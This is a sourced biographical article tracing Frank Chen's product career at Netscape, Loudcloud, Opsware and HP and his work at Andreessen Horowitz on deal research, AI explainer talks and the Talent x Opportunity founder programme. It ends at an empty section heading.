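# Frank Chen's career from Opsware to Andreessen Horowitz

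## Before 2009: product jobs at Netscape, Loudcloud, Opsware and HP

Frank Chen is a software product manager who joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2009, the year it was founded, and became known there for talks explaining artificial intelligence to general audiences. Before that, he worked at software and computer companies, several of which the firm's two founders had started or helped to run.

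A product manager at a software company finds out what customers need, chooses which of their requests to build and in what order, and then works with designers and programmers until the product is released. Product managers rarely write the code themselves.

A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies in return for shares, and profits if those shares are worth much more when the company is sold or goes public. In Faith Driven Entrepreneur's *The Investor as a Servant Leader with Frank Chen of Andreessen Horowitz*, a podcast interview for Christian business founders, Chen gave rough figures: a couple of thousand entrepreneurs met in a year, 30 to 50 investments made, and perhaps 40 percent of those failing to return the money. By his figures, about one entrepreneur in fifty gets funding.

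Andreessen Horowitz is usually called a16z because its name has sixteen letters between the "a" and the "z". Its general partners are the senior investors who lead the firm and its investments. Other staff can hold the title of partner, as Chen does.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz. According to McKinsey Quarterly's *Find the smartest technologist in the company and make them CEO*, Andreessen helped write Mosaic, the graphical web browser that introduced much of the public to the internet, while at the University of Illinois, and then launched Netscape. Horowitz ran several product divisions at Netscape. Okta's board biography, *Ben Horowitz*, lists him as chief executive of Loudcloud, later Opsware, from September 1999 to September 2007, and then as a vice president at HP until October 2008. Chen also worked at all three companies.

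### Stanford, IBM, Apple, GO and Oracle

Chen earned a bachelor's degree in symbolic systems from Stanford University, with distinction. Worth's *Frank Chen*, the fullest of his biographies, adds that he was a member of the honor society Phi Beta Kappa. YesPress' *Frank Chen*, a machine-written profile, says the program combines computer science with linguistics, philosophy and cognitive science, and puts his student years in the 1980s. Artificial intelligence was then in a "winter", when interest and funding had dried up, though his a16z biography jokes that he was "too clueless to know this".

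Little is documented about the jobs that followed. The a16z biography lists his employers from latest to earliest, and the first four were, in order, IBM Research, Apple, GO Corporation and Oracle. Worth gives the first as "IBM" and describes his work at all four companies together as a mix of engineering, product management and developer relations (helping outside programmers build on a company's products). Titles are available for only two of the jobs, from a shorter biography on Faith Driven Entrepreneur's site that lists him as a technical writer at GO and a product manager at Oracle.

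GO was a start-up that tried to sell pen-operated tablet computers long before tablets became common. Chen joined in 1990, according to YesPress. Zonebourse's *Frank Chen*, a career listing on a French-language stock market site, lists him as a senior technical writer there in 1994. Both could be right if he stayed four years. But the Zonebourse listing plainly came from a database with little human checking, since it describes GO as a Minneapolis processor of pre-cut fruit and vegetables founded in 2004 and records Chen's Stanford bachelor's degree as a graduate degree. Its dates appear below because they are the most complete set for his early career, but they are less reliable than their precision suggests.

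### Netscape and Respond.com

The biographies agree that Chen was director of product management at Netscape. Zonebourse dates the job from 1995 to September 1999. If those dates are right, he can only have worked at Oracle briefly, between GO and Netscape. Zonebourse also lists a job with the same title at New Aurora Corp., ending one day before the Netscape job. No other biography mentions New Aurora, and the entry is probably a duplicate of the Netscape one.

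Netscape was famous for its browser, but Chen worked on its LDAP directory and security products. He led a team drawn from several departments that defined, shipped and marketed them, according to 20VC's *a16z Partner Frank Chen on The Future of Car Ownership* (2019), the page for a podcast interview. LDAP, the Lightweight Directory Access Protocol, is a standard way for programs to look things up in a shared directory over a network. Without a shared directory, a company's mail system, payroll system and customer website each keep a separate list of users and passwords, and when an employee leaves, someone has to delete the name from every list. With a directory server, all of these programs check passwords and permissions against one list.

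These were big systems for their day. E-Commerce Times reported that version 4.0 of Netscape Directory Server could hold more than 50 million users and answer 5,000 queries a second. Bell Atlantic used it in the system that let customers view their bills online. The security products included software for issuing digital certificates, small files that each tie a name to a cryptographic key. A website can use a certificate to recognise a customer's computer without asking for a password, and the company that issued it can cancel it at any time. Lehman Brothers used certificates to establish who somebody was and the directory to decide what that person could see. After Netscape had ceased to be an independent company, Red Hat, the Linux company, agreed to buy both the directory server and the certificate software.

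Horowitz was also vice president of Netscape's directory and security line, according to the Okta biography, so the connection that shaped the rest of Chen's career very likely began there.

Chen went from Netscape to a vice president job at Respond.com, an internet company that matched buyers with businesses that could supply what they wanted. According to Worth and Zonebourse, he was in charge of product development. The Faith Driven Entrepreneur biography lists his area as products and user interface design, and adds that he led the consumer web services. Zonebourse gives 31 March 2001 as the end date for this job.

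### Loudcloud: running other companies' websites

Andreessen and Horowitz had meanwhile started Loudcloud in 1999. It sold managed services, which means it ran customers' websites and servers for a fee. A retailer or broadcaster that wanted a large website at the time needed network engineers, database administrators, security specialists and people to watch the machines at night. All of them were hard to hire, and Loudcloud offered to do their work instead.

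Loudcloud's *Form 10-K* (2001), its annual report to the US stock market regulator, describes the arrangement. Loudcloud rented space in other firms' data centers and filled it with its own equipment. Each customer got a separate compartment of dedicated machines, and a shared pool of spare servers was available to anyone who needed more capacity. The core services covered the three layers of a website: the web servers that receive visitors' requests, the application servers that work out what each visitor should see, and the databases, where Loudcloud kept five copies of every piece of data. A "staging" service gave the customer a smaller replica of the site for testing changes before the public saw them. Much of the attraction was that customers generally bought no hardware or software, but this meant Loudcloud had to pay for the equipment.

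Loudcloud ran all this on Opsware, a program it had written for its own use. Opsware automated setting up and managing servers, which administrators had previously done by hand. In April 2001 the company introduced a pilot version meant to run inside a customer's own data center.

Chen probably arrived at about that time, if Zonebourse is right about when his Respond.com job ended; YesPress has him at Loudcloud in 2000. According to Worth, he spent his first year as Western Region deployment director, not in product management. He oversaw the teams that designed, installed and managed the systems of all the West Coast customers, including Ford, Fox Sports, Blockbuster and the cinema-ticket seller Fandango. The Faith Driven Entrepreneur biography has nearly the same list, with Nike in place of Ford, and describes the work as running data center operations. So for about a year he dealt directly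 with the problem that Opsware's software existed to solve, because he was responsible for large numbers of servers that belonged to well-known websites. Worth lists him as director of "Product & Services" for the rest of his time at Loudcloud.

### The sale to EDS in 2002

Loudcloud went public in March 2001 at $6 a share, after the internet boom had ended, and lost nearly $500 million as a hosting business, according to CRN's *Loudcloud Completes $63M Sale*. In June 2002 it agreed to sell the hosting operation to Electronic Data Systems (EDS), a much larger company that ran computer systems for businesses and governments.

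Loudcloud set out the terms in its *Definitive Proxy Statement for Special Meeting* (2002), when it asked shareholders to approve the sale. EDS paid $63.5 million in cash, subject to adjustments, and took over the customer contracts, the equipment and many of the debts. Loudcloud kept its cash and the Opsware software, and promised to stay out of managed services for three years. Under a separate agreement, EDS would license Opsware for at least $52 million over three years, and Loudcloud had to build specified features for it. The board argued that the sale would bring in money, reduce the cash the company needed to operate, and let it put all its effort into software. In the same document, Loudcloud admitted that it had "limited experience" of selling software.

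EDS wanted the licence because of the scale of its operations. It had more than 50,000 servers in 14 major data centers, as well as 140 smaller and client-owned sites. *EDS buys Loudcloud Web-hosting business* (Washington Technology, 2002) quoted an EDS executive who expected Opsware to save more than $100 million over the term of the agreement. Loudcloud's shares rose 31 cents on the news to $1.94 (CNN Money, 2002), still only about a third of their IPO price. Andreessen, the largest shareholder, had once hoped to make Loudcloud "the EDS of the Internet" (Information Age, 2002).

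Reports differ slightly on what happened to Loudcloud's staff. CNN Money reported that the company cut roughly 140 jobs, 36 percent of the total, and that most of those people moved to EDS. Information Age reported about 120 cuts, almost a third of the staff, with another 140 people going to EDS. The percentages fit the second account well. If 140 people were 36 percent of the staff, Loudcloud employed about 390, and 120 is a little under a third of that. On those figures, about 130 people would have remained in the new software company.

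Chen was one of those who stayed. The sale closed on 15 August 2002, and Opsware's *Form 10-K* (2003) describes the renamed company as a provider of data center automation software, which installs, configures, patches and checks large numbers of servers and network devices without manual work on each.

### What Opsware's software did

Suppose an operating system's maker releases a fix for a security hole, and a bank has 300 servers that need it. To install it by hand, an administrator first has to find out which machines run the affected version, often from an outdated spreadsheet. On each server, the administrator then has to log on, check which patches are already there, copy and install the new one, restart the machine and make sure the bank's own programs still work. At twenty minutes per server, the job takes a hundred hours. Over that many repetitions someone skips a step, and a month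 later no one can say for certain which servers are safe.

With a product like Opsware's, an administrator writes a requirement once as a policy, such as that every server of a certain type must have a particular patch. The software compares the servers with the policy, lists those that do not comply, and installs what is missing. It can repeat the comparison later to catch a server that someone has since rebuilt from an old copy. Opsware (2006) announced most of these functions in its System 6 range, as audits with automatic repair, policies covering patches and software settings, and a dashboard that showed managers how many servers complied. A subscription service supplied new security alerts and compliance policies.

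*Opsware Plants a 'Virtual' Leg Up* (Boulton, 2007) lists patching, setting up new servers and managing the configuration of applications among the chores that the software took over from administrators. By System 7, in September 2007, Opsware could chain such tasks together. *Opsware Injects Automation into Data Center* (Musich, 2007) describes one sample workflow, in which the software prepares a physical server, installs virtualization software that lets it act as several "virtual" machines, and creates those machines. It then installs the operating system with its patches, installs the application, adds the new server to the group that shares incoming traffic, and switches on monitoring.

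Chen was a vice president in the part of the company that decided what these products should do. Worth gives his title as vice president of Products and User Experience "for a broad set of" the automation products. User experience covers the interface and, more broadly, how easily a customer can get a job done with the software. Ease of use was a concern at Opsware. The 2006 announcement promised an entirely redesigned interface for managing thousands of servers, and a year later Jean-Pierre Garbani, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Musich that the core products had not been easy to use, which had put off many clients. No source connects Chen with the redesign or with the problems Garbani described.

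Chen was also not the top product executive by the end. In April 2007 Opsware bought iConclude, which made software for automating step-by-step IT procedures, and in June it made iConclude's former chief executive, Sunny Gupta, executive vice president of products. siliconindia's *Opsware names Sunny Gupta EVP of Products* (2007) described the post as leading "all product efforts at the company" and reporting to Horowitz. As a vice president, Chen had a more junior product role than Gupta from then on, though it is unclear whether he reported to Gupta directly. Server automation also had its own senior vice president and general manager, Jason Rosenthal, whom Musich quoted that September.

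### HP, and the question of his titles

Hewlett-Packard (HP) bought Opsware in September 2007. It paid $14.25 a share in cash, which valued the company at about $1.6 billion after subtracting its cash and debt, according to Fenwick & West, Opsware's law firm. Chen joined HP Software through the acquisition and stayed until the summer of 2009.

Biographies differ on his role at HP. Worth lists him as vice president of Strategy, helping HP understand and act on the rapid spread of virtualization in its customers' servers, networks and storage. 20VC, Zonebourse and The Org's *Frank Chen*, another online career listing, give his title as vice president of products and UI design. His titles at the earlier companies vary in much the same way.

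| Biography | Respond.com | Loudcloud | Opsware | HP Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | VP, product development | Western Region deployment director; director of product and services | VP, products and user experience | VP, strategy |
| Faith Driven Entrepreneur | VP, products and UI design | Director of client services | VP, products | Not listed |
| 20VC | Not listed | Not listed | VP, products and UI design | VP, products and UI design |
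| Zonebourse | VP, product development (to March 2001) | Not listed separately | Senior director (2001 to 2003) | VP, products and UI design (2007 to 2009) |
| The Org | Leadership position, no title | Leadership position, no title | VP, products and UI design | VP, products and UI design |

These biographies all date from after he joined a16z. News coverage from his years at Opsware and HP would be better evidence, but the people in it are more senior: Gupta, Rosenthal, chief technology officer Tim Howes, and Horowitz.

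Some of the differences are small. A company could easily use "user experience" and "UI design" for the same job. The entry listing Chen as senior director from 2001 to 2003 makes sense if he then became a vice president. Otherwise, it leaves a four-year gap during which every other biography places him at Opsware. "Client services" fairly describes the deployment job at Loudcloud, though not the product role that Worth lists after it.

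The HP titles are harder to reconcile, because strategy and product design are different kinds of work. The three biographies that agree may amount to a single source, since career listings often copy from each other or from a person's own online profile. The Worth biography is also the only one that describes the work, and virtualization certainly mattered to HP at the time. In a 2008 company announcement in World of Print, Horowitz, who by then headed the HP division that sold the automation software, promised closer development work with VMware, the leading virtualization company. Chen may have kept his Opsware title when HP took over and moved to strategy later. That would fit all the biographies, but none of them gives this sequence.

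Chen has talked about these years in public at least twice. In *10 Years Too Early*, Chen (2018) described his career to an audience at Entrepreneur First, a European programme for founders, alongside the industry's move from on-premises software to the cloud. The title fits his early work, which included pen tablets in the early 1990s and what was already called a cloud in 2001.

In February 2019 the podcast host Harry Stebbings asked Chen what he had learned at Netscape and Opsware. According to Deciphr AI's machine-generated notes, *20VC a16z Partner Frank Chen on The Future of Car Ownership*, Chen answered that building a big, lasting business is "a lot harder" than it looks from outside, and that Silicon Valley undervalues loyalty. He said people there stay at a company for an average of 1.4 years. Such frequent moves spread ideas, he said, but a company in trouble needs some people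 to stay. Chen himself stayed through Loudcloud's change of business and Opsware's sale. According to the notes, he had also worked with Andreessen and Horowitz for more than 25 years by then, but it would be about 24 at most if he joined Netscape in 1995.

Chen told Stebbings that he had got into venture capital "by accident", by following Andreessen and Horowitz. Horowitz had left HP in October 2008. According to Zonebourse, Chen left in July 2009 and started at a16z on 1 August.

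## 2009 to 2020: the deal and research team and the talks on AI

Andreessen and Horowitz launched their firm on 6 July 2009 with a $300 million fund, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Andreessen Horowitz*. Chen's start date of August 2009 comes only from career listings and profiles. YesPress puts him there "since day one", but August is a few weeks after the launch, and a16z's biography of him does not call him a founding partner.

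Scott Kupor also came from Opsware. He had joined Loudcloud shortly after it started, led its work on going public in 2001, and eventually ran customer services at Opsware. According to Stanford Law School's biography of him, Kupor was at a16z from the beginning, when it had three employees, and was responsible for running the firm day to day.

Venture capital firms were often little more than a few investing partners. Andreessen and Horowitz wanted a larger organisation, and Acquired's *Andreessen Horowitz Part II* (2021), a podcast history of the firm, describes how they paid for it. Venture capital firms charge the people whose money they invest a yearly management fee. A 2.5 percent fee on $300 million comes to $7.5 million a year, and other firms used much of that money to pay their partners. Andreessen and Horowitz took no salary for at least the first two years and spent the fees on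 staff. They thought an engineer who had started a company could learn to run it, given the contacts and help that an experienced chief executive already has. The larger staff had room for Chen, a product manager who was not a general partner.

### What the deal and research team did

According to his a16z biography, Chen "built and scaled" the deal and research team. It had two jobs: looking for outstanding founders the firm could back, and building up a store of knowledge about trends, technologies, products and people. His Worth biography describes the same work and adds that the team looked for investments "systematically". Neither biography gives a start date for the team, but Connie Chan, who later became a general partner, names Chen as her first hiring manager, so he was hiring by about the end of 2011.

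Much of the work of finding deals was meeting entrepreneurs who came to ask for money. In a 2018 interview with Software Engineering Daily, a podcast for programmers, Chen said he got to greet them and ask what they needed the money for. By his rough figures, the whole firm met about eight entrepreneurs every working day.

The team then had to judge which of these companies were worth backing. Chen told the podcast that he had seen many self-driving start-ups and began studying the subject to see whether any of them were "investable". He asked how the world would change, where that would leave room for a new company, and which company a16z should choose.

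He began with the cost of travel, saying that driving your own car cost about 80 cents a mile and taking a Lyft everywhere cost about $1.50. Some analysts expected rides in self-driving fleets to cost the same as driving your own car within about five years, and around 50 cents a mile within ten. If they were right, most people would stop buying cars and pay for rides, and companies in the car business would sell mainly to fleet operators.

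Chen estimated that a new fleet operator would need billions of dollars to take on Lyft and Uber from scratch. It would have to recruit drivers, put enough cars on the road to keep waiting times short, and learn where people wanted to go at any given time, down to the block and the minute.

Chen also saw an opening for start-ups in maps, even though Google already had Google Maps. He pointed out that Google Maps is for people, who can see the kerb for themselves, while a self-driving car needs a far more detailed map with the kerbs marked so that it can plot a safe path. Such maps were a separate product that someone still had to make, and the firm had funded a start-up that made them, which the interview transcript calls "Deep Maps".

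Chen also had to find out whether companies' claims to use AI had any substance. By December 2017 nearly every start-up he saw was making such claims, he said in *Frank Chen will make you a believer in AI*, published by the software company Mixpanel. Some used the technology in a new way, while others mentioned it because their marketing chief had told them to. So he asked founders which machine learning techniques they used, and advised them not to reply, "The best ones, I'm sure." Otherwise he treated AI companies like any others and looked for technology that produced something of value.

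The store of knowledge is the least documented part of the work, and neither biography describes its form or names its writers. Such a store is useful because an investor about to meet a founder in an unfamiliar market needs to know who the competitors are, what the technology can already do, and whom to call for an opinion.

General partners normally lead the final investment decisions, and it is unclear how much say Chen had in them. 20VC's page for his February 2019 interview lists Branch as his most recent investment. Branch lent to people in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria who had no credit history, using data from their phones to predict who would repay. The entry could mean that Chen led the deal or only that he had worked on it.

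The firm funded few of the founders it met, so turning them down was a regular part of the work. In the 20VC interview, Harry Stebbings asked Chen what he found hardest about his job, how to say no to an entrepreneur, and how to learn about a new industry quickly. The episode page lists the questions but not his answers.

Chen's 2018 interview shows how he learned about self-driving cars. He collected striking figures, such as the share of Los Angeles taken up by parking lots (14 percent), and compared the new industry with familiar ones such as airlines. A few manufacturers supply a larger number of airlines, often through leasing companies, and passengers are loyal to the airline and hardly notice who made the plane. Chen thought self-driving fleets might develop in the same way, with riders choosing Lyft or Uber and not caring about the make of the car.

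### Connie Chan and the rule on general partners

Chen hired Chan at a16z when the firm had fewer than 30 employees. In *A Personal Update* (Chan, 2024), she announced that she was stepping back after more than 12 years and thanked the people who had helped her. She wrote that Chen "took a bet on me and for many years taught me investment frameworks", meaning set ways of judging whether a company is worth backing, but she did not describe them. She gave more space to Jeff Jordan, the investor she was paired with when she arrived, and credited him with teaching her to judge ideas before they launched.

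Her promotion to general partner ended the firm's nine-year rule that every general partner had to have been a founder or chief executive. Counting nine years from the firm's launch puts the promotion in 2018, which fits her remark that she had spent the previous five years backing founders in the role. None of Chen's biographies lists him as a founder or chief executive, so the rule would have barred him from becoming a general partner during his first nine years at the firm.

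### The primer of June 2016

Chen's public work on AI grew out of the same research. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo was in Seoul playing Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In *The Dream of AI Is Alive in Go* (2016), a podcast released during the excitement, Chen and his a16z colleagues Steven Sinofsky and Sonal Chokshi, an editor at the firm, discussed why people cared about a computer winning yet another game and whether this time was different.

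Three months later the firm posted Chen's best-known talk, *AI, Deep Learning, and Machine Learning: A Primer* (2016), a 45-minute slide presentation. Its description lists him as head of the Deal and Research team. *Artificial Intelligence Primer from Frank Chen of Andreessen Horowitz* (Kinsella, 2017), an article on a site about voice technology, gives the fullest account of the talk and recommends it to "novices".

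Class Central's online course listing, *AI, Deep Learning, and Machine Learning*, divides the talk into 15 parts. The talk opens with the excitement in Silicon Valley and the history of AI, including early machine translation and expert systems. It then covers the reasons for the new enthusiasm, how neural networks work, and how deep learning fits into machine learning. The second half is mostly examples, from everyday products to language and food preparation, and the last part is about putting deep learning "inside" other software.

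In the historical part, according to Kinsella, Chen described five abilities that researchers originally thought a machine would need to match human intelligence: reasoning, knowledge about the world, planning, understanding language, and perceiving its surroundings. They expected general intelligence to emerge from the combination. Progress came in bursts, each ending in an "AI winter".

Expert systems were one such burst. Programmers built them by asking specialists how they made decisions and writing the answers down as rules, such as which test to give a patient with certain symptoms. The method works only if specialists can put their knowledge into words, and nobody can write down complete rules for recognising a face. Kinsella reports that Chen worked on a tool for building expert systems as an intern at IBM in the early 1990s, although the order of jobs in Chen's biography suggests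 that it was earlier.

Chen called deep learning, in which nobody writes the rules, "the complete opposite approach". A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units, joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, the computer shows the network a picture and compares the network's guess with the right answer. It then changes the strength of each connection slightly to make the next guess a little better. After many thousands of pictures, the network can usually recognise things in new photographs.

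Researchers had known about neural networks for decades, so the AI winters need a further explanation. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* traces the boom to three developments. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist in Toronto, kept working on neural networks when almost everyone else doubted them. Fei-Fei Li's ImageNet project provided an enormous set of labelled pictures to learn from, and Nvidia made it possible to use its graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. The boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, a network that combined all three. Chen said more briefly in the World Economic Forum's *Why AI is entering its golden age* (2017), an interview reprinted from the Wharton business school, that deep learning combined with large amounts of data produced more accurate predictions than ever before.

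The primer's most vivid example was a self-driving car that one person had built in a garage in 2015. For comparison, the talk's description cites the first driverless car race held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2004, when the best of 20 teams covered 7.2 miles. In 2007, the best cars managed 60 miles in city-like conditions.

The talk describes AI as it was in 2016. Since then, large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can converse, write and program, have come to do many tasks that once needed separate specialised systems. Self-driving cars have entered public service, and a16z later filmed a ride all over San Francisco in a Waymo car.

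Chen ended the primer with advice for start-ups. He said that all serious applications would need deep learning, just as serious computers had needed Intel chips, and that a16z now expected to see it in the companies it met. As an investor, he stood to gain if AI companies did well.

The robotics writer Frank Tobe recommended the primer a month after it appeared, calling it "a worthwhile investment of your time" in *Deep learning is the most fundamental advance in AI research* (Tobe, 2016). Kinsella was equally positive six months later. Mixpanel's introduction to its interview reported that demand for Chen's expertise had suddenly risen after the primer. Chen later wrote that he had published the primer in July 2017, which cannot be right if Tobe recommended it in July 2016. Chen may have been thinking of its sequel, which reached YouTube in July 2017.

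### Later talks, articles and podcasts

The sequel was *The Promise of AI*, a talk of about 45 minutes on what companies were doing with the technology. The firm released it in May 2017 together with the AI Playbook, a website for beginners with examples and sample code. Chen (2017) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that hundreds of large companies, start-ups and government agencies had asked the firm how to get started with AI. He had found good technical tutorials, but no "Chapter 0" for product managers, business leaders, policymakers and programmers new to the field. He credited Diego Doval with building the site, writing most of the code and drafting the text from Chen's "hand-wavy guidance". Michael Wee, a member of Chen's team, also worked on it.

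Chen spoke regularly at the a16z Summit, the firm's annual event. In *AI: What's Working, What's Not* (2017), which introduces him as an "operating partner" as well as head of the team, he tried to separate the hype about AI from what already worked. He made similar points in his interviews that December, saying that systems for one narrow task, such as recognising a photograph, worked well but that nobody knew how to build a general intelligence. His figures varied between interviews. He told Wharton that there had probably been five AI winters and that existing techniques would keep businesses occupied for at least 20 years, but the same month he told Mixpanel six to eight winters and at least ten years.

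Self-driving cars were his other main subject. In *16 Questions About Self-Driving Cars* (2017), Chen discussed open questions, such as whether cars would become fully automatic in stages or all at once, and whether they needed lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. McLellan (2017) wrote up the talk for readers at Cadence, a maker of chip design software, in *Frank Chen of a16z on 16 Things About Autonomous Vehicles*, and noted that Chen had picked cars because the market was so large. *Cars and Cities, the Autonomy Edition* (Chokshi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) continued the discussion with Taggart Matthiesen of Lyft. Matthiesen also joined a Summit panel led by Chen, *Self-Driving Cars* (Matthiesen, Wu and colleagues, 2018). a16z followed with an eight-part video series, *The Autonomy Ecosystem* (2018), about how self-driving cars would affect roads, energy, insurance, the courts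 and shopping. Its first part has had about 24,900 views on YouTube, against 13,400 for *The Promise of AI*. Both audiences are modest and probably consist largely of people in the industry.

His last big Summit talk on AI, in November 2018, became an article in *Humanity + AI* (Chen, 2019). In it, Chen responded to headlines predicting mass unemployment and headlines predicting machines that outdo people at everything. He described dozens of products that used AI to help people, for instance by filling in a doctor's records during an appointment or delivering blood by drone. He identified several of the makers, including Branch and the drone company Zipline, as a16z investments. Another example was KoBold Metals, which used data to search for cobalt and was Chan's first deal as a general partner. The article is therefore partly a survey of companies the firm had backed, and most of its success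 figures describe results for the companies' own customers. Business Insider reproduced the whole presentation a week later in *This presentation from an Andreessen Horowitz partner* (2019).

Chen also interviewed researchers for the firm's podcast. In *Machine Intelligence, from University to Industry* (Schuler and Chen, 2017), he spoke with Cameron Schuler, from an Alberta institute whose researchers had solved checkers and built a program that played one form of poker almost perfectly. In a16z's *The History and Future of Machine Learning*, Chen discussed the field's history with Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. In *Companies, Networks, Crowds*, he and Chokshi interviewed Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, who write about technology and the economy.

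In July 2020 he and Chokshi recorded a 33-minute episode on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that programmers could now try. They discussed what such models would mean for business and for the definition of intelligence, according to the episode notes in MyPodcastData's podcast directory, *Explorez tous les épisodes de AI + a16z*. ChatGPT brought language models to the general public more than two years later.

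| Posted | Title or subject | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2016 | *The Dream of AI Is Alive in Go* | Podcast |
| 10 June 2016 | *AI, Deep Learning, and Machine Learning: A Primer* | 45-minute slide talk |
| 6 January 2017 | *16 Questions About Self-Driving Cars* | 30-minute Summit talk |
| 11 January 2017 | *Machine Intelligence, from University to Industry* | Podcast |
| 8 February 2017 | *Cars and Cities, the Autonomy Edition* | Podcast |
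| 12 May 2017 | AI Playbook and *The Promise of AI* | Website and 45-minute talk |
| 7 December 2017 | *AI: What's Working, What's Not* | 30-minute Summit talk |
| 31 January 2018 | *Self-Driving Cars* | Podcast of a Summit panel |
| 2 February 2018 (first part) | *The Autonomy Ecosystem* | Eight videos |
| 22 February 2019 | *Humanity + AI* | Article from a 2018 Summit talk |
| July 2020 | GPT-3 | 33-minute podcast |

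The firm reissued two of the podcasts in 2024 for a new series about AI. The GPT-3 episode came out in May, and the firm admitted in a note that the speakers had not foreseen the boom that followed. In July it released the AlphaGo episode, which it misdated to 2015.

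## Since 2020: programmes for founders and his present position

In June 2020, a16z announced Talent x Opportunity (TxO), a programme to fund and train founders from outside the usual venture capital networks. Chen helped to launch it after his years running the deal and research team, and later became head of another a16z team that supports founders.

### Why TxO began and whom it sought

a16z's *Introducing the Talent x Opportunity Fund* (2020) appeared on 3 June, nine days after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and linked the programme to the outrage that followed. But the firm had already spent six months preparing it, so the idea goes back to about the end of 2019.

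In the announcement, a16z argued that venture capitalists cannot see people who lack the right education, contacts and business knowledge, however talented they are. Founders often reach an investor through someone the investor trusts, so a person who knows nobody in Silicon Valley has no one to introduce them. Five days later, ImpactAlpha's *Andreesen Horowitz and Softbank launch venture funds for diverse entrepreneurs* put the share of venture-backed founders who were Black at one percent.

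The firm wanted founders from "underserved communities (all backgrounds welcome)". Their products did not have to involve technology, but a16z hoped for an interesting business model, a niche market or a few early signs of demand. It put Nait Jones in charge of the programme. Jones had moved to Silicon Valley from the Midwest to start a company, then spent five years at a16z helping founders plan how to sell their products.

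### The money and the training

a16z's partners gave the first $2.2 million, and Ben Horowitz and his wife, Felicia, promised to match up to $5 million of other people's donations. The money went into a donor-advised fund at the Tides Foundation, a charity. In such a fund, donors get a tax benefit and the charity controls the money, though an adviser can recommend how to use it. According to a16z's *About txo*, the firm chose the companies to train and referred them to Tides, which made its own decision on each investment.

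In October 2020, Jones reported in *Announcing TxO's First Cohort* that more than 1,200 entrepreneurs had applied for the first round and seven companies had got in, or about one in 170. By Chen's rough figures, a16z's ordinary funds backed about one in fifty of the entrepreneurs they met, but the two rates are not strictly comparable because many people who want a meeting with a venture capital firm never get one.

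Most of the seven companies sold consumer goods. Oui the People made skincare products. Elite Sweets made protein-rich doughnuts, and two of its four founders were former University of Texas football players. Twin sisters who had designed sunglasses for Prince and Beyoncé ran an eyewear brand, Coco and Breezy. Breakr, one of the two music companies, matched independent musicians with online influencers who promoted their songs for a fee.

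Each company received $100,000 and in return gave Tides a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"), a contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next raises money. Each SAFE converted into 7 percent of the company, which valued the start-up at about $1.4 million.

All returns went back into the fund to pay for later founders, and neither a16z nor the donors could take any. If a company sold for $10 million while Tides still held its full 7 percent, the fund would receive $700,000, enough to back seven more start-ups on the original terms. a16z could still gain indirectly, because it did not rule out investing in TxO graduates through its ordinary funds, though it said this was not "an active goal".

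The training lasted ten months in the first year and was entirely online. Experienced company builders from a16z's network taught and mentored the founders, who presented their businesses at a virtual "demo day" at the end. The firm hoped the founders would then raise venture capital or use what they had learned to grow in their own way. Google was the main corporate partner, and Amazon and Fenwick & West, once Opsware's law firm, also offered support.

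Both the terms and the training changed later. In *Introducing Talent x Opportunity Spring ‘24 Cohort*, Ampadu (2024) announced an increase in the investment to $175,000 per team for the same 7 percent stake, which valued each company at $2.5 million. By then TxO normally took two groups a year, and a16z described the training as a 16-week course, partly online and partly in person.

The programme also came to concentrate on culture. The 2020 announcement had invited almost any kind of business, but the later selection criteria included whether the founders had "cultural secrets" that established companies lacked. A founder might, for example, know from experience what a certain group of customers wants and why the existing brands fail to supply it. Applicants also needed a US company that was already running, and a16z looked at their revenue, customers and social media followers. *Introducing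 the Talent x Opportunity Spring 2025 Cohort* (Ampadu, 2025) presented the last group that the firm announced, five companies using software in fashion, gaming, media and music.

In 2024 TxO added a grant scheme for non-profits that help people who lack connections get technology jobs. It offered up to three grants of up to $50,000 each, and the recipients were Teach.Empower.Achieve., Unlocked Labs and VetsinTech.

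TxO had invested in 27 companies by February 2023. The total reached 45 companies and 68 founders that September (Ampadu, 2023, *Meet the Talent x Opportunity Fall 23 Cohort*), and eventually more than 60 companies and nearly 100 founders. If each company received the standard amount, the programme invested roughly $7 million in five years, a tiny sum for a firm that now manages more than $100 billion.

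### Chen's part and the handover to Kofi Ampadu

According to his a16z biography, Chen "helped launch" TxO, which aims to find "cultural geniuses" and help them build large, lasting businesses. A shorter biography in Future, a16z's online magazine, describes him as an operating partner who "oversees" the initiative. An operating partner at a venture capital firm generally helps companies and does not lead investments.

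Neither the launch announcement nor Jones' post about the first group mentions Chen. Jones also spoke for TxO about a year after the launch, in Product Hunt's *7 consumer products backed by a16z’s TxO*. Chen may have supervised the programme while Jones ran it and spoke for it, or he may have taken charge after Jones. The Future biography is undated, but the page lists a podcast Chen recorded about the worldwide semiconductor shortage, which was major news in 2021, so he probably held the role in 2021 or later.

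This leaves Chen's daily work on TxO largely undocumented. No source credits him with selecting a particular company or teaching a particular course, though his experience of judging start-ups would have been useful for choosing companies and planning the training.

Kofi Ampadu, who had founded a venture fund for consumer goods companies, later took over TxO, probably by early 2023. The third group's announcement, a16z's *Meet the next Talent x Opportunity Founders* (August 2022), carried only the signature of "The TxO team". Ampadu signed the next one, *Welcoming the Talent x Opportunity Spring ‘23 Cohort*, on 9 February 2023, and a16z's *More About Kofi* describes him as TxO's leader. He could have started well before he signed anything, and it is unclear whether he succeeded Chen, Jones or both.

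Ampadu told participants on 16 October 2025 that the firm was "pausing our existing program to refine how we deliver on it". The firm also laid off several TxO staff, according to *VC Giant Andreessen Horowitz Pauses Its Fund For Underserved Founders* (2025), an article based on TechCrunch's reporting and published by POCIT, a site for underrepresented people in technology. In February 2026, POCIT's *a16z Partner Departs After Firm Pauses Fund For Underserved Founders* (2026) relayed another TechCrunch report, that Ampadu had left a16z. He appeared to have worked most recently at Speedrun, the firm's accelerator for start-ups. Neither event has a documented connection with Chen, who appears to have handed over TxO more than two years before the pause.

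### Early Stage Venture Programs

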